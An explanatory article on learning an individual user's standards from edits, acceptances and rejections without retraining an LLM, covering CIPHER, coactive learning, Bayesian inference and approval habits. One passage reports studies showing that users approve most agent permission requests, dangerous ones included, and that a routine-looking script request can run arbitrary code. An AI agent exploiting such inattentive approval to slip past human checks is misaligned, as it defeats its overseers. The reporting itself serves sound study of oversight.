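# Learning One Person's Standards from Edits, Acceptances and Rejections without Retraining the Model

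## What is learned, from which signals, and why the weights stay fixed

When an AI assistant drafts text, writes code or answers customers, the user keeps the output, edits it or discards it. These reactions are evidence of what that user considers good work, and a system can use them to adapt a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text in response to text. Many such systems do this without retraining the model. They store what they have inferred outside the model and give it the relevant part with the next task.

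Suppose an assistant drafts summaries of research reports for a magazine editor's news page, and also her letters to contributors. She prints some summaries unchanged, rejects others, and shortens most of them, usually by cutting an opening sentence that announces the topic. But she adds a friendly first line to the letters. She never explains these decisions. After a few months, several hundred drafts are on file, each with a record of what she did to it. A competent human deputy would have stopped writing those opening sentences long before then.

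### The evaluator and her signals

The editor is the evaluator, the person whose standards the system tries to learn. In other settings the evaluator is a programmer, a reviewer or a medical specialist. Nobody has written the editor's standards down, and she might struggle to list them herself. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, call the preference behind such edits latent because the system cannot observe it. They say it may change with the kind of document, and conjecture that plain language can describe it, in a phrase as short as "bullet points".

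Explicit feedback is a judgement or wish that the evaluator states, such as a two-star rating or the instruction "no more than 120 words". An implicit signal is behaviour that carries information about a preference although she did not offer it as a rating, such as printing a summary untouched. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes explicit signals as often highly informative but typically sparse. Even faint implicit signals can help predict preferences. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 crowd workers as they read LLM responses. A model that predicts which response people prefer reached 64% accuracy with those traces, compared with 55% from the text alone.

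Xu and colleagues class corrections, like ratings, as explicit signals, whereas Gao and colleagues class edits as implicit because the preference behind an edit has to be inferred. The second usage suits the editor better, because her shortened summary shows what she wanted this time but not whether she objects to length or to introductions.

### One person's preferences and the average

Developers already train models on human preferences, but they combine the preferences of many people. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of responses and developers fit a reward model that predicts their choices. Developers then train the LLM towards responses that the reward model scores highly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues showing that, when annotators differ in ways the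 data do not record, fitting a single reward model amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average rank.

For example, suppose three editors rank summary lengths from best to worst as short, medium, long, and two others rank them as medium, long, short. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, medium wins with seven points, while short gets six and long gets two. Yet three of the five editors ranked short first, and short would beat either other length in a head-to-head vote.

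*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a 2026 position paper, adds that such losses accumulate. Its example is a user in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style, who gets a model that matches none of these preferences. Keeping the editor's record separate from everyone else's avoids the averaging but leaves much less data to learn from.

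### The loop around a frozen model

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. In a frozen model, the weights are not changed for individual users. The editor's assistant and her colleague's can run on the same model, with only the input differing. That input, called the prompt, contains the task, the source document, any instructions, and any information the system supplies about the editor.

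Each round begins with an output. Gao and colleagues write $x_t$ for the context in round $t$ (the report to summarise, say) and $y_t$ for the draft. The editor's reaction turns the draft into $y'_t$, and if she changes nothing, $y'_t = y_t$. They measure her effort by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Counted in words, going from "The new study clearly shows that prices rose" to "The study shows prices rose" takes three deletions, so the distance is 3. Gao and colleagues count tokens, the words and word fragments that an LLM processes. The aim is to make the total over all $T$ rounds small:

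$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_{\text{edit}}(y_t, y'_t)$$

This total includes every early mistake, because there is no separate training phase and the assistant learns from every use. The total has no obvious way to include an outright rejection, which leaves no edited text to compare with the draft.

The system can then infer a preference by asking an LLM what would explain the change from $y_t$ to $y'_t$, as Gao and colleagues' method CIPHER does. The LLM writes a preference description, a short text stating what the person wants, such as "open news summaries with the finding; leave out introductory sentences". A system can also skip inference and store the two texts as a pair. Pairs placed in a later prompt serve as in-context examples, past cases for the model to imitate.

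Descriptions, rules and examples go into a store, the editor's preference memory. Before the next draft the system has to select from it, since a rule about summaries would spoil a letter. Retrieval is this selection of the stored items most relevant to the present task. A common method relies on embedding similarity. A separate model converts each context into a list of numbers, an embedding, in such a way that texts with related content get lists that point in similar directions. The system compares two embeddings $u$ and $v$ by the cosine of the angle between them,

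$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

and takes the stored items with the highest values. A new research report should then bring up what the editor did to earlier summaries. The selected items enter the prompt, the model writes the next draft, and the editor reacts again.

A user's reactions can also correct a tool's choice of what to reuse from her past prompts. *Promptile* (2026) describes a tool that suggests fragments of those prompts and records whether the user accepts, rejects, replaces or revises each one. If she keeps rewriting a certain kind of preference, the tool keeps the revised version and offers it first in similar contexts. It gives a fragment lower priority in situations where she often rejects it.

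Running this loop for hundreds of rounds with real editors is expensive, so researchers often substitute a simulated user, an LLM told to act as a person with given preferences. They also choose how that user behaves. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), a "strong" user edits for every preference on its hidden list, while a "weak" user edits for only a few each time. The magazine editor on a busy afternoon is probably closer to the weak user.

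### Older systems with the same design

Search engines had a version of this loop in the 1960s, called relevance feedback. A user marks some of the first results as relevant, and the system rewrites the query to resemble them. *Improving Retrieval Performance by Relevance Feedback* (Salton and Buckley, 1990) gives an example with two search terms, "retrieval" and "information". The weights are 0.7 and 0.3 in the query, and 0.2 and 0.8 in a document the user likes. Averaging the two gives a new query with weights of 0.45 and 0.55, much closer to that document. As with a frozen model, only the input changes, and the collection and matching procedure stay the same. Salton and Buckley also warn that a badly designed reformulation can easily make results worse.

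Research on recommender systems offers a way to weigh behaviour as evidence. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky built a television recommender from viewing records alone. They split each record into a guess about whether the viewer liked the programme and a degree of confidence in that guess, because the viewer may have fallen asleep with the set on. Confidence is $1 + \alpha r$, where $r$ is the number of times the person watched the programme. With $\alpha = 40$, which worked well for them, two full viewings give a confidence of 81, and 70% of one viewing gives 29. Programmes a person never watched count as weak evidence of no interest, with a confidence of 1.

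The closest precedent for the editor's assistant comes from translation. Arthern worked with the translators of the Council of the European Communities, whose documents often repeated whole passages from earlier ones. In *Machine Translation and Computerized Terminology Systems* (1978), he proposed storing every text with its translations. For each sentence of a new document, the computer would print the nearest stored equivalent, a translator would complete the translation, and the finished text would be added to the store. Translation memories of this kind later became standard tools, but they reuse an organisation's past wording without inferring why a translator changed it.

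### Reasons for leaving the weights alone

The alternative is per-user fine-tuning, which changes or adds weights for one person. Researchers who decide against it mostly give their reasons in their introductions, without measurements there, so those reasons are claims to test in the comparison with fine-tuning.

The first reason to keep the weights fixed is cost. Gao and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model like GPT-4 separately for millions of people would quickly become very expensive. Small add-on sets of weights, known as adapters, reduce the expense somewhat. A separate version for each user is also hard to maintain. *PersonaEdit* (2026), which personalises models by editing their weights, lists the difficulties: how often to update each version, how to undo an edit, how to protect privacy, and how to stop repeated edits from interfering with one another. CIPHER, which keeps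 the weights fixed, still has running costs because it adds up to three LLM calls to each round.

One argument for keeping the weights fixed is that the editor should see the benefit of a correction in her next draft, and retraining takes too long. *Learning from Post-Editing* (Denkowski, Dyer and Lavie, 2014) describes the same problem in machine translation, where weeks or months could pass before a translator's corrections reached the system. It solved this by updating the system after every sentence, including some of its numerical parameters. Speed is therefore a reason to avoid slow batch retraining, but not every change to a model's parameters. However, the statistical translation systems of 2014 were far simpler than an LLM.

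Safety testing is another reason to keep the weights fixed. Developers test a model extensively before release, and Gao and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can forfeit the guarantees those tests offer. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) similarly argue that each weight update calls for a new evaluation and risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before. A frozen model is still the one the developers tested. It runs with a prompt they never saw, but the argument assumes that this matters less than changing the weights.

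Tablan and colleagues, whose company builds memory systems for AI agents, add that a memory stored outside the model can still be used after the model is replaced. They had two models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, handle simulated banking requests and save written rules from their corrected failures. Each model did better with the other's rules than with none. Mistral's success rate rose by 22 percentage points and Sonnet's by about 7. The rules came from verified solutions to the same tasks, and such rules are much easier to transfer than an editor's taste. Tablan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which one model's memory made another perform worse.

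The remaining reason is that the editor can read a written description and correct it. If it lists adjectives among her dislikes, when she dislikes only promotional ones, she can change it. Fixed weights alone do not guarantee this. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, also leave the weights unchanged but produce no written description. They record a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing text, for a first response and for a later one that follows the user's feedback. They average the difference over a user's past conversations and add a multiple of it to the activations whenever the model answers that user. In a test with 40 simulated users and an LLM as the judge, the best setting raised the smaller of two models from 1364 to 1605 on Elo, the chess rating scale. A gap of that size corresponds to winning about four comparisons in five. The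 method needs access to the model's internals, and it stores information about the user as a list of numbers that an editor could not read or correct.

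## What an acceptance, a rejection or an edit implies about a preference

The editor's file shows what she did with each draft, and a system has to infer from that what she wants. This requires an assumption about how preferences produce behaviour. Most methods assume that people choose the option they like best from those they have, with some mistakes. The hard part is often knowing what the options were.

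### Behaviour as a noisy choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put this assumption in a general form. They were writing about robots, but the mathematics also fits an editor and her drafts. A reward function $r$ gives each outcome a number for how much the person values it. She picks from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$, and a grounding function $\psi$ maps each option to the outcome it leads to. Discarding a draft, for instance, leaves her with a summary to write herself. The probability that she picks option $c^*$ is

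$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}$$

The numerator grows exponentially with the reward, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\beta$ describes how reliably she picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random. If two outcomes differ in reward by 1, she picks the better one 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 95% of the time at $\beta = 3$.

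Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by assuming that a person's choices fall short of the best option by some average amount. Of all the distributions with that shortfall, this one has the highest entropy, so it adds no other assumption about her mistakes. Real mistakes often have a pattern, though. No value of $\beta$ describes an editor who never reads past the first paragraph and so always misses the faults after it.

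The options are often implicit, because nobody hands the editor a list. Carried over from robots to drafts, the sets that Jeon and colleagues describe look like this:

| What the editor does | Options she is assumed to have | What her choice suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the draft | Use it or discard it | The draft is better than none |
| Rejects the draft | Use it or discard it | No draft is better than this one |
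| Edits it, read as an improvement | The draft or the edited text | The edited text is better than the draft |
| Edits it, read as a correction | Every text a few changes away | The edited text is the best of those nearby |
| Edits it, read as a demonstration | Every possible summary | The edited text is the best of all |

An acceptance is only modest evidence that a draft meets an editor's standards, even when she has read it carefully, because she may think it mediocre and still prefer it to starting from scratch.

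A rejection reveals more about an editor's preferences if she could have edited the draft instead, because she probably saw no easy repair. Jeon and colleagues call the choice between types of feedback a meta-choice. They simulated a person who could either correct a robot's path or switch the robot off. In one layout, every available correction led through lava, so the person switched it off. A learner that took the unused option into account assigned a higher probability to the person wanting to avoid lava than a learner that ignored it. But this only helps if people choose the type of feedback with some care. When the simulated person chose at random and the learner assumed otherwise, the learner's conclusions got worse. An editor close to a deadline, for example, may discard a draft that she would otherwise have repaired.

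Acceptances and rejections can also depend on what the person expected. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a learner according to how well it did relative to their expectations. If the editor does the same, she may reject a draft in June that she would have accepted in January, because the assistant has improved and she now expects more of it.

### One rejection and one acceptance

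Once a system has probabilities for each reaction, it can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hypothesis about the person's preferences. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed reaction under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the system considers two hypotheses about the editor, "wants it short" and "indifferent to length", and gives each a probability of 0.5. It then shows her a long draft. She accepts it with probability 0.3 if she wants it short and 0.8 if she is indifferent to length. By the formula above with $\beta = 1$, using the long draft is worth 0.85 less to her than discarding it if she wants it short, and 1.39 more if she is indifferent.

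She rejects the draft. The probability of that was 0.7 if she wants it short and 0.2 if she does not mind, so

$$P(\text{short} \mid \text{reject}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.78$$

Had she accepted it, the result would have been

$$P(\text{short} \mid \text{accept}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = 0.27$$

Now suppose that she accepts 70% of drafts without reading them, and reacts as before to the rest. If she wants it short, the probability that she accepts a long draft rises to $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.79$. If she is indifferent, it rises to $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.94$. These two numbers are close together, so an acceptance barely distinguishes the hypotheses:

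$$P(\text{short} \mid \text{accept}) = \frac{0.79}{0.79 + 0.94} = 0.46$$

A rejection still gives a probability of 0.78. She rejects only drafts she has read, so the probability of a rejection falls to $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$ under one hypothesis and $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$ under the other. Both fall by the same factor, which cancels when the system rescales, so the ratio stays at 3.5 to 1. Unread acceptances therefore make rejections rarer but no less informative. If she also discarded some drafts unread, for example to clear a backlog, rejections would become less informative too, as acceptances do when some are unread.

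A system that doesn't account for people accepting drafts unread can become confident of the wrong preference. An editor who wants short summaries but reads only 30% of the drafts accepts about eight long drafts out of ten. After eight acceptances and two rejections, a system that allows for her habit assigns a probability of 0.75 to her wanting short summaries, while one that assumes she reads every draft assigns 0.005. More data of the same kind would make that error worse, because the acceptances would keep outweighing the rejections.

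### Wrong assumptions about the options

An unread acceptance misleads the system, which treats it as a choice between two options when the editor considered neither. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied the general problem, in which a person chooses from one set of options and the learner assumes another. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing that the shop also sells a plainer, cheaper packet with more peanuts in it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both infers a preference for flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

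The same thing can happen with drafts. Suppose the assistant shows the editor a 140-word summary and keeps versions of 60 and 80 words behind a "more options" button. She doesn't notice the button and uses the long version because the only alternative she sees is writing one herself. The system treats her choice as if she had compared all three. Let each extra 20 words lower the reward by 1 if she "wants it short" and raise it by 1 if she "wants it long", with $\beta = 1$. The probability of picking the longest version is then 0.013 under the first hypothesis and 0.94 under the second. If both hypotheses started at 0.5, this one choice lowers the probability of "wants it short" to about 0.01, even though she never turned down a shorter version.

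Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of such errors by simulating people who demonstrated routes across small grid worlds. They defined regret as the reward lost when the robot acted on the belief it formed from the wrong set of options instead of the belief it would have formed from the right one. Average regret was close to zero when both sets contained the best option. It rose to 0.23 when the person lacked the best option but the robot's assumed set included everything the person did have. When the assumed set also left out some of the person's real options, regret averaged 2.06, with a worst case of 24.7. In such cases the person's choice can be the worst option in the assumed set, and the robot then learns the opposite of what the person prefers.

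Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming an option set that is too large rather than too small, since an oversized set tends to leave the robot underconfident and makes complete reversals less likely. They drew most of their option sets at random, so this advice applies on average. It would not help with the hidden button, because adding "no summary" to the assumed set still leaves the two unseen versions in it and so changes little. A record of what was on the editor's screen would fix the problem.

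### Edits that are better but not best

An edit tells the system more than an acceptance or rejection does, because the editor supplies her own alternative. But her edited summary is rarely the best she could write. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) presents a method that only requires the user's version to be better than the system's. Shivaswamy and Joachims designed it for search engines, film recommendations and translation.

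As before, $x_t$ is the context in round $t$, $y_t$ the draft and $y'_t$ the editor's version. Her utility $U(x,y)$, the value of output $y$ to her in context $x$, is a weighted sum of features:

$$U(x,y) = w_* \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of numbers that describe the output, such as its length or whether it opens by announcing the topic. The vector $w_*$ holds the importance she attaches to each feature, and the system does not know it. If $y^*_t$ is the best possible output, her feedback is $\alpha$-informative when

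$$U(x_t,y'_t) - U(x_t,y_t) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big(U(x_t,y^*_t) - U(x_t,y_t)\big) - \xi_t$$

The left side is the improvement she made. The bracket on the right is the improvement that was possible, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the share of it that she can be relied on to achieve. If the draft is worth 4 to her, the best summary 10 and her edited version 7, she has made half the possible improvement, which satisfies the condition with $\alpha = 0.5$. The slack $\xi_t \ge 0$ covers the rounds in which she falls short. If she is careless and leaves a text worth 3, she is 4 short of the required 7, so a slack of 4 satisfies the condition.

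The system keeps its own estimate $w_t$ of her vector, starting from zeros, and always presents the output that scores highest under it. After her edit it applies the perceptron update, named after an early learning algorithm:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(x_t,y'_t) - \phi(x_t,y_t)$$

Suppose the two features are length in hundreds of words and the presence of an announcing sentence. A 160-word draft with such a sentence has features (1.6, 1). The editor returns 120 words without it, or (1.2, 0). The update adds the difference, (−0.4, −1), to her preference vector, so both length and announcing sentences now count against a draft. If the assistant later offers a draft that is too short, at 40 words, she will add some, and the value for length will rise again. The update changes only this small vector, which belongs to one user, and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. A system could apply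 the vector by having the model write several drafts and showing her the one with the highest score.

The method learns only from edits. If the user accepts the draft, the update is zero, and if she rejects it without writing a replacement, there is nothing to subtract the draft from.

Shivaswamy and Joachims prove a limit on the average regret, the average gap in utility between the best output and the one the system presented. After $T$ rounds,

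$$\text{average regret} \;\le\; \frac{\bar{\xi}}{\alpha} + \frac{2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

where $\bar{\xi}$ is the average slack per round, $R$ is the greatest length a feature vector can have and $\lVert w_*\rVert$ is the length of the user's true vector. With $R = \lVert w_*\rVert = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the second term is 0.4 after 100 rounds and 0.2 after 400. Four times as many edits halve it. The first term depends on her carelessness and need not shrink at all. If the slack averages 0.1 per round, that term stays at 0.2 however long she works with the system. Neither $\alpha$ nor the slack has to be known in advance, because the algorithm never uses them.

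The system always presents the output that scores highest under its current vector, so her edited text scores no higher than the draft under that vector. The proof uses this to show that each update adds at most $4R^2$ to the squared length of $w$, so after $T$ rounds the length is at most $2R\sqrt{T}$. The product $w_{T+1} \cdot w_*$ equals the sum of all her improvements and cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so her improvements add up to at most $2R\sqrt{T}\,\lVert w_*\rVert$. Each improvement closes at least a share $\alpha$ of the gap, apart from the slack, so the gaps add up to at most this bound divided by $\alpha$, plus a term for the slack. Shivaswamy and Joachims also show that no algorithm can beat the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate in general.

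They checked the basic assumption against records of 16 students using Google. Human assessors judged that moving the results a student had clicked to the top of the list improved the ranking for about 60% of queries and worsened it for about 10%. This supports the idea that ordinary behaviour yields improvements, but clicking on a search result is much simpler than rewriting a paragraph.

### Small vectors and large models

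*Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to LLMs. It extends the bound to nonlinear learners by replacing the second term with one that depends on the learner's total error in predicting preferences. Its algorithm, CoRLL, trains adapters rather than a separate user vector, so the model does not stay frozen. With simulated edits, CoRLL kept improving even after more than 35% of the edits meant to improve summaries were making them worse. It also learned more than a system trained on choices between two of its own drafts. However, the simulated editor was a model trained for the task, so its edits contained expert text that the learner might not have produced. A human editor's changes do the same to the extent that she writes better than the assistant.

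Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, learn a small vector for each user from choices between two answers, and leave the model unchanged. Their LLM tutor has six prompts, each for a different teaching style, and the student chooses between answers from two of them. The vector has seven numbers, six for how much the student likes each style and one for how closely the student follows an automatic rating of which style suits the question. The system sets a new student's starting estimates from what it learned about earlier students. Over sessions of 24 questions, with LLMs playing the students, this removed 44 to 48% of the avoidable loss from showing two styles at random.

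With so few observations, a single best estimate hides a lot of uncertainty. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) fits a new user's vector by logistic regression over features learned beforehand, which is stable but yields only one vector. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead compute a probability distribution over the vector, which shows the trade-offs that a few choices leave unresolved. In simulations that matched their assumptions, their 90% intervals contained the true value about 89% of the time after both 10 and 25 comparisons. They use this distribution to merge several specialised models, but the same calculation could guide the choice of a prompt.

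### Three readings of one edit

Coactive learning treats an edit as a comparison between two texts. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* describes two other ways to interpret an edit and compares what a learner can get from each.

As a preference pair, the edit shows only that $y'$ is better than $y$. This reading allows for an editor who stops halfway, but it discards how much better the new text is and how far it remains from what she wants. It also relies on her edits usually going in the right direction. *Principled Fine-tuning* states this as a balance condition,

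$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_*(y' \mid x)}{\pi_*(y \mid x)}$$

where $q(y' \mid x,y)$ is the probability that she turns $y$ into $y'$, and $\pi_*$ is the probability that an ideally adapted model would write a given text. If the ideal model is ten times as likely to write $y'$ as $y$, she must be ten times as likely to change $y$ into $y'$ as to change it back.

A system that treats an edit as a demonstration takes the edited text as an example of what the assistant should have written. It can learn the user's vocabulary, rhythm and layout from her exact wording. But it discards the draft, so it loses the information about what she disliked, and it treats every sentence she left alone as something she would have written. *Principled Fine-tuning* proves that this reading can leave an error that more data will not remove. The error is larger when the original drafts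 are far from ideal and when a single edit is unlikely to produce the best text.

An assistant that learns from edited drafts can mistake its own errors for the user's preferences. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) describes an assistant that wrongly concludes that the user likes a question-and-answer format. The user wants a summary for young children and edits the draft to suit them, but leaves the questions and answers in because they were already there. If the assistant treats the edited text as a demonstration of what the user likes, it will take the format as confirmation of its wrong conclusion.

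Treating an edit as a penalty reduces it to a single number, usually the edit distance. This number is easy to add up over months, and it covers drafts that the editor accepts, which score zero but yield no preference pair. But it doesn't record what she changed. Deleting the three words that identify a confidential source produces a smaller edit distance than reordering a paragraph, although the deletion matters far more. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* compares two three-line poems about hot dogs with a plain sentence on the same subject. The first poem is 17 edits away from the second and only 16 from the sentence, so edit distance misses the form that the two poems share.

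Assigning zero cost to an accepted draft is also a problem, because a system that learns from cost has no incentive to improve its idea of the user's preferences once the user stops editing (*PREDICT*, 2024). If the user tolerates adjectives she would rather not see, the cost is zero and the system has no reason to remove them.

Whether edits work better as demonstrations or as preference pairs depends partly on how thoroughly people edit. *Principled Fine-tuning* tested both by training a model on simulated edits of summaries. With edits from the strong simulated user, who corrects everything, training on demonstrations reduced later editing from 0.95 to 0.54 edits per word of the draft. With edits from the weak user, it had almost no effect (0.93). Preference pairs did better with the weak user (0.83) but increased editing with the strong one (1.08). Training on both together led to less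 editing than either alone for both users, at 0.21 and 0.36. With a frozen model, in-context examples can combine the two, since each pair shows both the wording the person chose and the wording it replaced.

### Many descriptions of the same edit

None of these readings identifies the reason for an edit. Suppose the editor cuts the sentence "This report examines house prices in three cities" from the start of a 160-word summary. She may dislike introductory sentences, the phrase "this report", or summaries over 155 words. She may also have cut it because the headline already mentions the cities, or because the page was one line too long that day, in which case the cut reflects no lasting preference. If these explanations predict the edit equally well, then by Bayes' rule the edit does not change their relative probabilities.

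To tell whether the editor has a word limit or dislikes introductions, the system needs a draft for which the two explanations predict different responses, such as a 160-word summary with no introductory sentence. If she reads it and uses it unchanged, a word limit becomes less likely and a dislike of introductions more likely. An acceptance can therefore be useful evidence if she has read the draft and one of the possible explanations predicted a change.

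*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes the same difficulty for choices in general, since the options usually differ in many ways at once. Its method attributes choices to a few meaningful factors and states those factors in plain language. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, favouring such factors made predictions of further choices more accurate. Letting participants correct the stated factors improved the predictions again, evidently because people knew something about their own reasons that their choices had not revealed.

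Some edits also correct faults that almost anyone would correct. Wang and colleagues turn a user's past feedback into a vector that steers the model's activations, and they assume that this feedback improves responses for that user on average. To test whether the result was personal, they gave five simulated users vectors derived from other people. With the smaller model, a user's own vector scored 32 to 72 Elo points higher than the borrowed ones, depending on the settings. The best setting had gained about 240 points over no vector. Much of that gain seems to come from changes that many users want. It makes little difference to the editor whether her assistant improves for general or personal reasons, but a system that treats every correction as her personal taste will misdescribe her.

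Sometimes the system lacks the feature that explains an edit. The editor shortens news summaries but lengthens letters to contributors. If length is a single feature, no weight vector can agree with both kinds of edit, because the weight on length would have to be both negative and positive. *Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2017) describes a system that asks the user why the latest version is better when no vector can account for all the edits so far, and adds the answer as a new feature. For example, a traveller replaces Central Park with a museum and explains that she prefers indoor activities in winter. The paper shows that missing features add a separate term to the regret bound, alongside the one for careless edits, and that a good answer removes the largest part of the missing-feature term. This method relies on contradictions coming from missing features. A user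 who edits inconsistently could also produce them, and the system might then ask her for a reason after every edit.

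## Reasons other than preference for accepting, rejecting or editing

A person may accept, reject or edit a draft for reasons that have little to do with their standards. The editor may print a summary because she prints everything on press day, or rewrite one because a figure in it is wrong. If the system treats these reactions as preferences, it will store rules in her preference memory that she does not hold.

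### Habit and workflow

Programming tools keep some of the most detailed records of people accepting and rejecting AI output. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 66,000 suggestions that 113 developers at a large technology company received over six months, across 12 projects. Each suggestion appeared as grey text in the code editor, and the developer could accept it with one keystroke. The study compared accepted and rejected suggestions by the developer's recent history, the project's recent history and the circumstances of the moment, including the suggestion's length, its similarity to the code above it, the time of day and the version of the editing software.

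Accepted and rejected suggestions differed mostly in their history. Accepted suggestions tended to come from developers and projects that had accepted many before, and they followed longer pauses between suggestions. Among the features of the current context, only the software version made a clear difference, with more acceptance in older versions. The company attributed this to the newer code libraries in newer versions, which a model trained on older data handles less well. The suggestion's length and its similarity to the existing code made no significant difference.

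Jiang and colleagues then trained a small neural network on 12 of these features, none of which describes the suggestion itself. It still predicted the developer's decision correctly 92% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections. Removing the software version lowered its accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and removing the developer's past acceptance rate lowered it by about 4. Developers may well have judged the code on its merits, since the researchers had no measure of whether a suggestion did what the developer intended. But if a system can predict acceptances this well without information about the suggestion, success at predicting them is poor evidence that a system has learned anyone's standards.

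People also differ in how much they let an assistant do, whatever the task. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, which are programs that write code, run commands and change files. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much independence they gave their agents, while the kind of work, such as testing or planning, explained only 2%.

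A system can correct for habit by comparing each reaction with the person's usual acceptance rate. An acceptance from a programmer who takes one suggestion in ten is more informative than one from a colleague who takes nine in ten. This correction needs some history of the person's reactions before it works, and it reveals little about the preferences of someone who accepts nearly everything. The system should also record which model wrote each draft, or a model upgrade will look like a change in the person's taste.

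### Approval without reading

Many users of coding agents accept nearly everything. Agents often ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 97% approval rate for the company's coding agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93% from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes "approval fatigue", the tendency to stop paying close attention after many requests.

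Users who read every request carefully would still approve 97% of them if 3% of the commands were bad. Telling careful users from careless ones therefore requires knowing which requests deserved a refusal, so Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

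An approval in these tests was weak evidence that a command was harmless. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, so even if they approved every harmless one, an approval multiplied the odds that a command was harmless by only 1/0.864, or 1.16. Late in a session the factor was about 1.05. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also published the results in support of a product change, which replaced most permission prompts with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

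Claude Code's users are much more critical of plans than of permission requests, rejecting 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. A system designed to learn what a user cares about should therefore give more weight to her decision on a plan than to the fortieth permission she grants in a day.

Users' accounts fit this pattern. A third of the 107 software practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved requests by default. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver some work and read none of the generated code. Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may come from habit, fatigue or a deadline.

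A system also can't assume that a person who is careful about one thing is careful about another. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Among the other developers, 67% did, which was not a significant difference. Sometimes even close reading would not reveal a problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py, which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Similarly, the editor may not be able to tell that a summary misstates a finding if she doesn't have the original report.

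One remedy is to give rejections more weight. When a person accepts some work without reading it, rejections become rarer but no less informative, as the Bayesian example showed. But at an approval rate of 97%, only three reactions in a hundred would be useful.

Another is to check whether the person read the draft. Chang and colleagues logged their crowd workers' mouse and gaze positions about ten times a second over 1,336 sessions, using a webcam to estimate gaze. The 64% accuracy mentioned earlier came from 695 sessions in which workers compared two responses side by side. Without the gaze data accuracy fell to 63%, and without the mouse data to 61%. The further a worker had read into a response, the more likely she was to prefer it. Mouse data were most useful for long responses, which people have to scroll. An assistant could use such data to give less weight to the acceptance of a long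 document that the editor never scrolled through. This would mean monitoring the editor, and Chang and colleagues warn that their results may encourage companies to track people without consent.

### The effort of correcting

An attentive reader will still leave a fault alone if fixing it is too much trouble. In the notation of coactive learning, she edits only when

$$U(x,y') - U(x,y) > c$$

where $c$ is the cost of making the change, measured on the same scale as her utility. An untouched draft then shows that no improvement she considered was worth more than $c$. Before a deadline $c$ is high, so a draft that she would have edited on a quiet morning goes through unchanged.

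The effort an edit takes also depends on the kind of change. Deleting a sentence is easier than writing one, and some participants in an experiment by Gröner and Chiou only cut text. A system that took such edits as complete corrections would infer that these people wanted only shorter texts.

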